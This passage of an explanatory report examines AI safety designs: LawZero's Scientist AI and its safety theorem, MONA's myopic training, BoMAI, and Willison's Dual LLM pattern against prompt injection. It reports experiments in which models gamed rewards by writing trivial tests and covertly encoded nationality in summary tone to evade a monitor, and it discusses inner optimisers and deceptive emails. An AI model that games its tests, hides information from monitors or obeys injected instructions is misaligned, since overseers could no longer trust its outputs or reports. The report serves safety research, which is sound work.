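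Even the literal rule allows agents that act on things other than people. A program could query the AI for the probability that a chemical reaction yields more than 90% at each of 20 temperatures, run the reaction at the temperature with the highest probability, add the result to its next query and repeat. None of these queries is about an agent, and the harm filter would probably not block ordinary chemistry.

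### Objections and replies

Critics such as Raymond Douglas, whose chess classifier can also be used to play chess, think the line between agents and non-agents is too sharp. LawZero can fairly defend the general idea by replying that it treats agency as a matter of degree, and that lowering goal-directedness and affordances reduces the risk even if neither reaches zero.

The objection is stronger against the 2025 paper's claim that the system has no freedom in choosing its output because each query has a single correct probability. This is true only of a perfectly trained system, and the paper acknowledges that a real network will be imperfect. The 2026 safety theorem concerns whether the resulting errors could combine to cause serious harm.

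Another objection is that a model will give wrong answers if it ignores its own influence. LawZero's response has changed. The 2025 paper suggested having Scientist AI make predictions about a simulated world in which it does not exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but a published forecast can then be wrong, as with the counterfactual oracle.

In the 2026 design, the Predictor instead estimates what would happen if the scaffold released a given number, and the scaffold looks for a number that would remain accurate after its release. In the bank example, both 0.2 and 0.95 meet this condition. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing between such answers without regard to consequences, such as by taking the one that commits least about the future. Bengio and colleagues also let the scaffold prefer the answer with the lower predicted harm, here 0.2. This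 resolves the objection if the estimates are accurate, but Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. It also moves the choice between a calm bank and a panic from the Predictor to the scaffold.

The practical objection is harder to answer. The exact probabilities the system is trained to match are generally impossible to compute, and LawZero's accuracy claims apply only as data and computing power grow without limit. With finite resources, Bengio and colleagues rely on safety margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Bengio also says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so a small Scientist AI would not be enough. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he plans to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or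 AI companies to fund training at the scale of the leading models.

### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), though TRT World reported $30 million. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work on Scientist AI was under way and that they were testing each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

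LawZero has published few results. In late November 2026, its research page listed three works: the 2025 proposal, the March 2026 overview, and an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence it had been processing at the time. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy.

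One of the disturbances, dropout, is also a common training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to tell that it is in training. That is a reason to worry about models that behave well only during training, but it is not a test of Scientist AI. The list also omits the July 2026 paper, but that paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor and leaves tests of contextualisation and of the paper's own assumptions about language to future work.

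A less ambitious version might arrive sooner. The short-term plan in the 2025 paper was to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates the risks of a request, while work on the full design continued. Such a guardrail could be useful, but it would start from a model that had already learned to imitate people and had probably gone through reinforcement learning. It would therefore lack the main training-based limits of the full design, and LawZero's own diagnosis suggests it might have goals that nobody specified.

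## The 2026 safety theorem for Scientist AI

A perfectly trained Predictor would report exactly the probabilities that follow from its prior and its data. A real one will make errors, and a particular combination of errors could let serious harm past the guardrail. The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues shows that the chance of training producing a Predictor with such a combination of errors is at most the product of two numbers: the share of dangerous Predictors among untrained networks of similar accuracy, and the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The proof takes a few lines, but it is hard to show that the two numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues know of no practical way to compute either one directly.

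### What makes a Predictor dangerous

The designers first specify a harmful event *H*. For instance, the system might copy its weights to an outside server, or help one company gain more than a set amount of computing power. The *residual risk* of a Predictor *Q* compares a system that releases whatever passes *Q*'s guardrail with a system that releases nothing:

*a*(*Q*) = logit *P*ₙ(*H* | do(release what passes)) − logit *P*ₙ(*H* | do(release nothing)),

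or zero if the difference is negative. *P*ₙ stands for the ideal probabilities that training aims at. A Predictor is *dangerous* if its residual risk exceeds a limit that the designers choose.

Suppose the chance of *H* under *P*ₙ is 0.0010 if the system releases nothing and 0.0020 if it runs with *Q*. The residual risk is then about 0.69, so *Q* counts as dangerous if the limit is 0.5. If *Q* raised the chance only to 0.0015, the residual risk would be 0.41 and *Q* would not count as dangerous.

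The definition measures danger against *P*ₙ, not the real world. If every available trial of a drug had missed the same side effect, a Predictor that matched *P*ₙ exactly could rate the drug as safe and patients could be harmed, but the definition would not count that Predictor as dangerous. The definition also assumes that releasing nothing is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that settings where doing so carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

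### How the bound works

Training minimises a loss that is zero only if the Predictor matches *P*ₙ on every query. A *loss band* is the set of Predictors whose loss falls in one narrow interval, such as 0.20 to 0.21. They are about equally accurate overall but make their errors in different places. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialisation, when the weights are still random.
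- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

Pr(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof averages over bands. At any step, the Predictor is in some band. Within that band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad times the band's initial share, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands cannot raise this bound.

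As an invented example, if R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If C_bad is instead 10⁹, the bound is 1, which holds for any training process and so gives no assurance of safety.

The paper also has a simpler result that does not use C_bad. If training makes the Predictor approach *P*ₙ, the system becomes as safe as one that uses *P*ₙ itself. But this holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and developers will stop training much earlier. The main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors they would actually have.

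The bound can be far too pessimistic, because it may combine the worst share from one band with the worst increase from another. For example, if training raises the share in one band from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ and in another from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁷, then R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10⁷. The theorem therefore allows a chance of 1 in 100, although neither band's share exceeds 1 in 10 million. An appendix to the paper avoids this by bounding each band separately.

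### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument that R_shell is small applies to harms that require many errors in the same direction. In one of the paper's examples, a Predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and *H* is severe harm to a large group of initially healthy users. A single bad reply would probably not cause this. The chatbot would have to make users more vulnerable over many turns, and the Predictor would have to judge each of those turns safe.

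With 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, that makes 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

The appendix has a geometric version of the argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each query. Predictors in the same band have arrows of about the same length that point in different directions. A Predictor is dangerous if a large enough fraction *v* of its arrow's squared length lies in the *m* dimensions that matter for the harm. If the arrow points in a random direction among *d* dimensions, this fraction is *m*/*d* on average, and the chance that it reaches *v* is at most

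exp[−(*d*/2) × *D*(*v* ‖ *m*/*d*)],

where *D*(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). To take invented numbers again, let *d* = 10,000, *m* = 100 and *v* = 0.05. A typical Predictor then has a fraction of 0.01, and the chance of reaching 0.05 is at most about 10⁻⁹⁰.

Both calculations give tiny numbers because they treat the errors as unrelated. A neural network answers every query with the same weights, so its errors on similar queries tend to occur together. If a Predictor has wrongly learned that flattering replies are harmless, that one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. If one Predictor in 100 made this mistake, the dangerous share would be 1 in 100 instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

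Bengio and colleagues allow for this possibility in the appendix, warning that the bound can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises, because Predictors in a band will then have large errors in those directions more often. If the typical fraction in the arrow example were 0.04 instead of 0.01, the same formula would give about 0.002. They acknowledge that they have not formally established a small R_shell for any specific scenario.

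If the designers set a stricter limit on residual risk, it permits less harm from the Predictors that meet it, but more Predictors then count as dangerous, which tends to raise R_shell.

### Whether training could make them common

Training makes some Predictors within a band more likely than others, even when they are equally accurate. This is a problem only if training favours the dangerous ones. Reinforcement learning on outcomes could do that directly, because a Predictor might earn more reward by misjudging harm. Consequence invariance, the rule that training never uses the effects of the Predictor's answers as a signal, is meant to prevent this.

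That leaves coincidence. Training responds to quantities such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, and these might happen to be linked with danger. Imagine that dangerous Predictors make up 10⁻⁹ of a band but 10⁻⁷ of the Predictors in its flattest regions. If training always ended in flat regions, it would multiply the dangerous share by 100. The appendix writes the largest such factor as *e*ᴷ and combines it with three other terms:

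dangerous share after training ≤ exp(*K* + *K*₀ + ln *N* − *S*).

*K*₀ measures how much the random starting weights favour dangerous Predictors compared with an even spread across the band. *N* is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm, and *S* measures how rare each pattern is. Starting the network with estimates near 0.5 should keep *K*₀ low, because a harmful answer can wrongly pass only if its estimate is well below 0.5.

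Bengio and colleagues expect *K* and ln *N* to grow with the number of errors that must coincide, and *S* to grow with the number of possible queries, which is far larger. In the arrow example, *S* is about 206. If the other three terms add up to 100, the dangerous share is at most about 10⁻⁴⁶. But if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises, *S* falls to about 6, and if the other terms still add up to 100, the theorem gives no bound.

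The argument that C_bad is small therefore relies on nothing in training pushing the Predictor towards being dangerous. This is a reasonable argument against a deliberate push, but a weaker one against an accidental push. Training plausibly favours networks that reuse the same internal computations across many queries, because such networks generalise better. Reuse also gives many errors a common cause, and a Predictor is dangerous only if many of its errors share a cause.

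### Which assumptions researchers could test

The theorem formally requires only that C_bad is finite and a technical condition that training cannot reach Predictors that were impossible at initialisation, but the wider case for safety requires much more.

| Assumption | Possible test | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band | Search narrow bands for them | A failed search does not establish a tiny share |
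| Training does not favour them | Check whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's state predict danger among equally accurate Predictors | Links that nobody thought to check |
| Training never rewards consequences | Inspect the training code | The stricter mathematical version, which is hard to test from behaviour |
| The Predictor understands factual statements as users intend | Compare its answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictions | Statements about things that nobody has measured |
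| The guardrail would be adequate if it used *P*ₙ | Work out how the risks of single answers add up | *P*ₙ itself, which is generally impossible to compute |
| The Predictor can express a correct causal model of the world | No direct test | The whole assumption |

The first test could refute the argument but could hardly confirm it. If researchers examined 1,000 randomly drawn Predictors from a band and found none dangerous, they could rule out a dangerous share above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. To support a share of 10⁻⁹, they would need to examine about 3 billion. They also could not get accurate Predictors by drawing random weights, since almost all random networks are inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics, and agree that such tests can refute the claim that R_shell is small but cannot certify it. The researchers would also need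 a stand-in for *P*ₙ to decide which Predictors are dangerous.

The assumption about the guardrail is easy to overlook. The guardrail checks each answer separately against a threshold *α*, but the definition of danger covers the system's whole run. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the system releases 1,000 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of *H* by 0.01. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the total is 10, which raises the probability of *H* from 0.001 to about 0.96.

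Designers could instead give the whole run a budget of 0.5 and divide it equally, but each answer could then add only 0.0005. The guardrail would have to distinguish a risk of 0.0010000 from one of 0.0010005, and probably no trained Predictor could do this reliably. If even *P*ₙ fails this requirement, the most accurate Predictors will be dangerous too, so improving accuracy does not help.

### Hidden optimisers and unspoken knowledge

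One long-standing worry about trained networks is that an *inner optimiser* could form inside them, a search process that pursues an objective the developers never rewarded. It might predict accurately almost all the time and give false answers only when they served its objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors makes no difference to the theorem. Whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy, they must form the same coordinated pattern, and such patterns are rare within a band.

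This reply is correct about the mathematics but assumes much of what is in dispute. An inner optimiser would be a single mechanism that produces many coordinated errors, so the number of errors is a poor guide to how rare it is. The loss might hardly register those errors either. For example, suppose safety questions make up a tenth of the training weight, spread evenly over a billion possible queries, and a Predictor gets 10,000 of them wrong at a cost of 5 units each. Its average loss rises by

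0.1 × (10⁴/10⁹) × 5 = 0.000005.

A difference this small would be very hard to notice among ordinary errors. Safety then depends on how often training produces such a mechanism, which the theorem accounts for only through C_bad.

A related objection is that the Predictor may have information that its explanations leave out, though training penalises explanations that do not support their conclusions. If the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a message containing a working recipe for a poison, and 0.8 to an injury if it does, it cannot consistently put the chance of an injury below 0.72.

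That helps only if the Explainer includes the recipe among the statements the Predictor evaluates and the Predictor does not wrongly assign it a low probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only if it leads to many coordinated errors, so this reply also depends on R_shell and C_bad being small.

The worry also applies to the target itself, since the hypothesis that best explains the data might involve a malicious agent. The paper argues that a posterior that gave this hypothesis significant weight would predict the agent's harmful acts and so make the guardrail stricter. This seems right for harms that the designers included in *H*, but the guardrail does not check for any others.

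Critics might also question whether approximate probabilities can be trusted when the exact ones are out of reach. According to the paper, approximation adds error but does not give the Predictor an incentive to steer the world. This reasonably answers the concern that hidden goals would return, but it is less reassuring about the guardrail, which can fail without any hidden goal if it consistently underestimates one kind of harm. Choosing a safety margin to cover such errors requires an estimate of the gap between *Q* and *P*ₙ, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

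### Criticism from outside LawZero

The closest independent criticism seems to concern Bengio's earlier work rather than this theorem. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on LessWrong, examines a 2025 result about a guardrail that considers many theories of the world and rejects an action if the most cautious plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those considered. The draft argues that this requirement is circular, because checking it would take the same assurance about the system's model of the world that the guarantee was supposed to provide.

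The 2026 paper makes a similar assumption, that some correct causal model is expressible in language, mathematics or code. The new theorem does not use this assumption, so the criticism does not refute the theorem. But without a correct model, *P*ₙ might be wrong about harm, so a Predictor that is safe according to *P*ₙ might not actually be safe.

The charge of circularity seems to apply more directly to C_bad. To show that training does not favour dangerous Predictors, researchers would have to know a great deal about which Predictors training produces, which is what the theorem is supposed to limit. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous Predictor as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but the theorem gives no figure for that chance. The announcement also calls the result a formal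 case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", which is closer to what the paper proves.

### Harms outside the theorem

The theorem addresses only danger that arises within the Predictor. LawZero notes that it does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that contain the Predictor. The paper also excludes interactions between several Predictors, data chosen to steer the result, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the system reads.

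Misuse is the simplest of these cases. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He had come to think that catastrophe was probably more likely to come from people using AI to concentrate power than from an unintended loss of control, partly because he now saw a technical way to prevent loss of control. He therefore wants international agreements alongside the technical work.

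Agentic systems are harder to dismiss, because the guarantees do not rule them out and LawZero intends to build them. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes from the 2025 proposal that keeping the system free of a scaffold depends on governance, since no theorem about training can prevent someone from adding one.

### Agents built on the Predictor

The 2025 essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives two reasons to expect pressure to build agents. First, an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to cure it, much as Armstrong's tool might recommend being turned into an agent. Second, a system that only observes often cannot tell causes from correlations, so a scientist has to run experiments. A commenter replied that a system can learn some causes without experiments, since causes generally come before their effects and people usually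 describe causes correctly. The author thought such a system could organise what people already know but would not be much of a scientist.

Bengio and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by separating the component that acts from the one that has to stay honest. Scaffold code or people can search databases and run simulations or experiments. The results reach the Predictor only as information attached to a query, and new documents go through contextualisation first. If a learned component chooses which searches to run, its developers should reward it for making the Predictor more accurate, not for what happens in the world. In the example of compound C, they could reward the component for finding a trial that improved the estimate, but not for persuading patients to take the drug.

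The benefit of this arrangement is that an auditor can read the goal, because it is written in code rather than spread through billions of weights by reinforcement learning. But she still has to judge what pursuing the goal will lead to, and for that she depends on the Predictor's estimates. The arrangement also helps only if the operator allows the audit.

LawZero plans to start with a guardrail for other companies' agents. In November 2026, Be Giant still presented the system in this role. Bengio told Wiblin that the next step would be an agent made from the same honest Predictor, which would estimate the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal *G* and a safety goal *S*. In symbols, the agent would choose

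*a*\* = arg max *Q*(*G* and *S* | context, do(*a*)).

This is the sales manager's program with a safety goal added. Suppose an honest email has a 0.31 chance of winning a renewal and a 0.30 chance of doing so without misleading the client. For a deceptive email, the chances are 0.45 and 0.05. The program sends the honest email. If a programmer deletes *S* from the formula, the program sends the deceptive one, even though the Predictor's honest estimates haven't changed.

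Bengio says he can reuse the mathematics of the safety argument for an agent whose Predictor was trained in a modified way. The July paper puts the design of such an agent outside its scope, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research. One difficulty is that an agent may have no equivalent of withholding an answer. A program that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could do more damage than one that finishes, so designers would have to find a cautious default for each task.

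The argument fails altogether if developers train the Predictor on feedback from its own actions. Imagine that they keep adjusting it towards versions that win more renewals. A version that underestimates the harm of misleading clients lets more deceptive emails through, wins more renewals and so gains ground. If dangerous versions start at one in a billion and each round of feedback doubles their odds, then after 30 rounds their odds have grown by a factor of

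2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion,

and they make up about half of the versions that training might produce. The rarity of dangerous Predictors at initialisation no longer offers any protection, because training now has a signal that leads to them.

Developers may still add records of how clients responded when they prepare the data for a later training run. However, the theorem applies to a single run on a fixed data set, so it does not cover errors that might build up over several runs in which an agent's own actions supply part of the data.

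## Rewarding a model one step at a time

LawZero's safety argument fails if developers train the Predictor on the results of its own actions. Developers often train agents this way because it works. A compromise is to keep rewarding actions but limit how far into the future the rewards extend. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes such a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to make an agent safer, not to make it non-agentic.

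The method targets *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps that achieve little separately. For example, a system might disable a sensor now to cheat later.

### Two ways of giving credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for everything that follows it. At step *i*, in situation *s*ᵢ, training favours the action

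*a*ᵢ = arg max [*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + E(*γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …)],

where *r* is the reward and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's opinion:

*a*ᵢ = arg max [*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*)].

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the *approval*, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without checking what the action leads to.

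Suppose the sales manager asks a model to propose how the company should count renewals and then to write to the clients. The overseer scores the proposal, and the model's reward for the emails is the share of clients that the company counts as renewed. The best emails reach 30% if the company counts signed contracts, but flattering emails reach 90% if it counts any friendly reply. The overseer finds the looser rule slightly odd and scores it a little lower than the stricter one.

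| Proposed rule | Overseer's score | Reward for the emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count signed contracts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Count friendly replies | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

With *γ* = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals and teaches the model to propose the looser rule. MONA compares only the overseer's scores, 0.6 for counting contracts and 0.5 for the looser rule, so it teaches the model to propose counting contracts. MONA then trains the model to write emails that win as many contracts as possible.

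The overseer had to score the looser rule lower, but she did not have to foresee the flattery. If she had given both rules 0.6, MONA would not have trained the model to prefer either one. If she had given the looser rule 0.7 because she expected good results from it, MONA would have taught the model to propose it. In an interview with MONA's co-author David Lindner, Filan (2025) raised a version of this problem that the researcher Richard Ngo had described. An overseer who reads the first paragraph of a book might approve it because she imagines the finished book selling well, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI.

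Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while an agent under MONA has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

### What the models learned

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same supervision for both. In one of them, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code received a reward for each test it passed, minus a penalty for length.

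After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model wrote more varied tests and sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

Filan asked why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since they were correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run the experiment with a score for correctness alone. This makes the result weaker evidence about short-sighted training alone, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was scored the same way and still learned to cheat.

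A second environment involved loans. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

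0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that scored well above this while the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference. Its accuracy was 30 percentage points lower, a loss that fairness requires in this invented scenario.

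The monitor had less effect than one might expect. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still taught the model to hide them. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality and that training reinforced this tendency.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and collect two rewards. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. MONA also reversed the behaviour in an agent that always cheated at the start of training. However, the overseer in these tests effectively knew the answer, because the approval came from a policy that already solved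 the task as intended.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The summariser again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to the tone.

They describe a range of ways for an overseer to approve actions. In the safest, she judges whether the action would help if she completed the task herself. In a more permissive one, she judges whether it looks useful given that the AI will continue. She could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, which would bring the cheat back without her understanding why. At the other extreme, she would let the whole task run and score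 each step by the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Heath (2026) began to explore this range in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using result files released with the MONA code. A neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while under MONA it cheated in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original files, so they are not an independent replication of the neural-network training.

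Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated whether the agent was behaving as intended, another estimated whether it was cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result does not show that learned approval is safe. It may not show that learned approval is useless either, because with longer training the agent could have improved or started to cheat.

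### What short-sighted training costs

The MONA paper gives AlphaGo's "Move 37" as an example of what its method would probably miss. Top Go players initially thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who could not see its value would not have approved it. Missing such a move would be a pure loss in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Giving up such moves is more attractive where the reward is a poor measure of what people want.

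An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the reward an expert would later collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best action at each step assuming the expert takes over afterwards. If the approval equals the reward that would follow from acting optimally, the agent itself acts optimally. These proofs assume accurate approval and perfect optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and fixing bad behaviour is usually enough.

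Developers also have to choose how much counts as one step. In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the paper, also titled *MONA*, a reader worried that an agent using a computer would learn actions that look good to a judge but accomplish nothing. Someone replied that an overseer who mistakenly approved opening a restaurant's menu could approve going back at the next step, and that the overseer should see the immediate result of each click. They also suggested that a step might contain about 100 such small actions. Larger steps make the agent more useful but leave more room to cheat within a single step, which MONA does not prevent. In the coding experiment, models sometimes passed their tests with code that listed the expected answers one by one, and the penalty for length discouraged this.

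### An agent in a sealed room

An earlier theoretical design shows how much more is needed to prove that an agent has no use for power. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn nothing. In episode *i*, which has *m* steps, BoMAI maximises only

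E(*r*ᵢ,₁ + *r*ᵢ,₂ + … + *r*ᵢ,ₘ).

BoMAI can plan across the whole episode, which MONA's training discourages. The room prevents its actions from affecting the outside world until the episode is over. Without the room, BoMAI could gain by influencing people outside who might change its rewards during the episode. Only rewards during the episode count, because otherwise BoMAI could gain by persuading the operator to do something after leaving. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle relies on a similar idea, since its reward is fixed before anyone reads the answer.

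These arrangements are not quite enough, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. Everything it has seen might fit equally well with the hypothesis that its reward is the number the operator types and the hypothesis that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into having someone alter the memory later.

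Cohen and colleagues therefore give each hypothesis a prior weight proportional to *β*^ℓ, where *ℓ* is the amount of memory it needs to predict events during an episode and *β* is between 0 and 1. They assume that a hypothesis needs more memory if it models the outside world as well as the room. If it needs ten extra units, a *β* of 0.5 makes it about 1,000 times less likely at the start, other things being equal, and a *β* of 0.1 makes it 10 billion times less likely.

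They prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes, though less and less often. They also prove that as *β* approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI plans with a hypothesis that gives it no reason to influence the outside world.

The proof requires the true description of the world to be among BoMAI's hypotheses, which would make the program impossibly slow to run. It also does not establish how many episodes must pass before its conclusion holds. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still makes only informal claims about the episodes before that point.

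BoMAI may also give the operator convincing answers that are wrong. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people could discover the mistakes and try again. That seems too optimistic for plans that people cannot check, such as Yudkowsky's DNA sequence for a cancer cure. BoMAI would have no reason to make the sequence harmful, or to make it safe in ways the operator could not recognise. MONA has the same weakness and lacks the protection of a room, since its agent acts in the world at every step.

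### From years of outcomes to a single output

Both designs fit into the ranking of training methods that Douglas's chess classifier prompted. A method ranks higher if it gives credit for results over a longer period, and if more has to happen in the world between the model's output and its score.

| Training signal | Period that earns credit | What lies between output and score |
|---|---|---|
| A company's share price | Years | Customers, rivals and markets |
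| Success at a long computer task | The whole task | The computer and whatever it can reach |
| BoMAI's reward | One episode | The room and the operator |
| MONA's reward and approval | One step | The immediate result and the overseer |
| A match with a recorded answer | One output | Nothing |

A method's place in this ranking does not determine what kind of model it produces. A developer could record all the actions of an agent trained on a share price, then train another model to imitate them. The second model's training signal would be at the bottom of the table, but the model could still be a capable agent.

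Weaker training signals might need extra computing power, and this doubt applies to MONA too. To use invented numbers, if one method instils a tenth as much agency per unit of training as another but needs 20 times as much training to reach the ability customers demand, the resulting model would be twice as agentic.

MONA's experiments do little to show whether rewarding one step at a time can teach a model new abilities. In the coding task, the weaker signal produced the better programmer because ordinary training mostly taught the model to cheat. But Gemini could already program, and the researchers had told it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Training may mostly have restored an ability the model already had, as post-training often seems to do.

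### Selection after training

A MONA-trained model is still agentic in this report's sense because training selects each action for its immediate reward and the approval it receives. For the same reason, MONA does not meet LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance. It does reduce multi-step planning that the overseer would not endorse.

Even that reduction is not guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reason about its goals within a single step and choose an action that commits its later steps to them. MONA does not reward such reasoning, but it doesn't remove the model's ability to do it. A scaffold that stores a plan and returns it to the model at each step would make long-term planning easier.

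The limit is training-based, so anyone with the weights could continue training with ordinary reinforcement learning. A program can also bring back selection by final outcomes without changing the weights. Suppose a MONA-trained coding model writes ten trivial tests in 1% of its attempts. If a program draws 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one contains the cheat is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

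If the program keeps the attempt whose code passes the most of its own tests, and honest attempts rarely pass all ten, it will usually choose a cheating attempt when there is one. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one cheating attempt exceeds 99%.

Developers could make the same mistake when they choose a model to release. If they trained ten versions with MONA and kept the one with the highest total measured reward, they would favour any version that had happened to learn the cheat. To preserve what MONA achieves, they would have to judge the versions another way, such as with tests the models had not written. Everyone who later built a program around the released model would have to do the same.

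## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

MONA's limit is in the weights, so a new program around the model can undo it. Security researchers have instead tried putting the limit in the program and assuming nothing about the weights. They did this to protect assistants that read email and web pages, not to build non-agentic AI. The threat was prompt injection, in which an assistant obeys instructions in a text it was only supposed to read. A language model receives the user's request and the text of an email in a single stream, and developers can't reliably make it obey only the request, but they can deny tools to the model that reads the email.

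### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, carries out the actions and passes data around.

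If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2 and displays it to the user, passing only the variable names to the privileged model.

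Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts an email into a fixed set of categories, such as "order" or "complaint", because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle relies on the same idea, that a word from a short list cannot carry an argument or an instruction.

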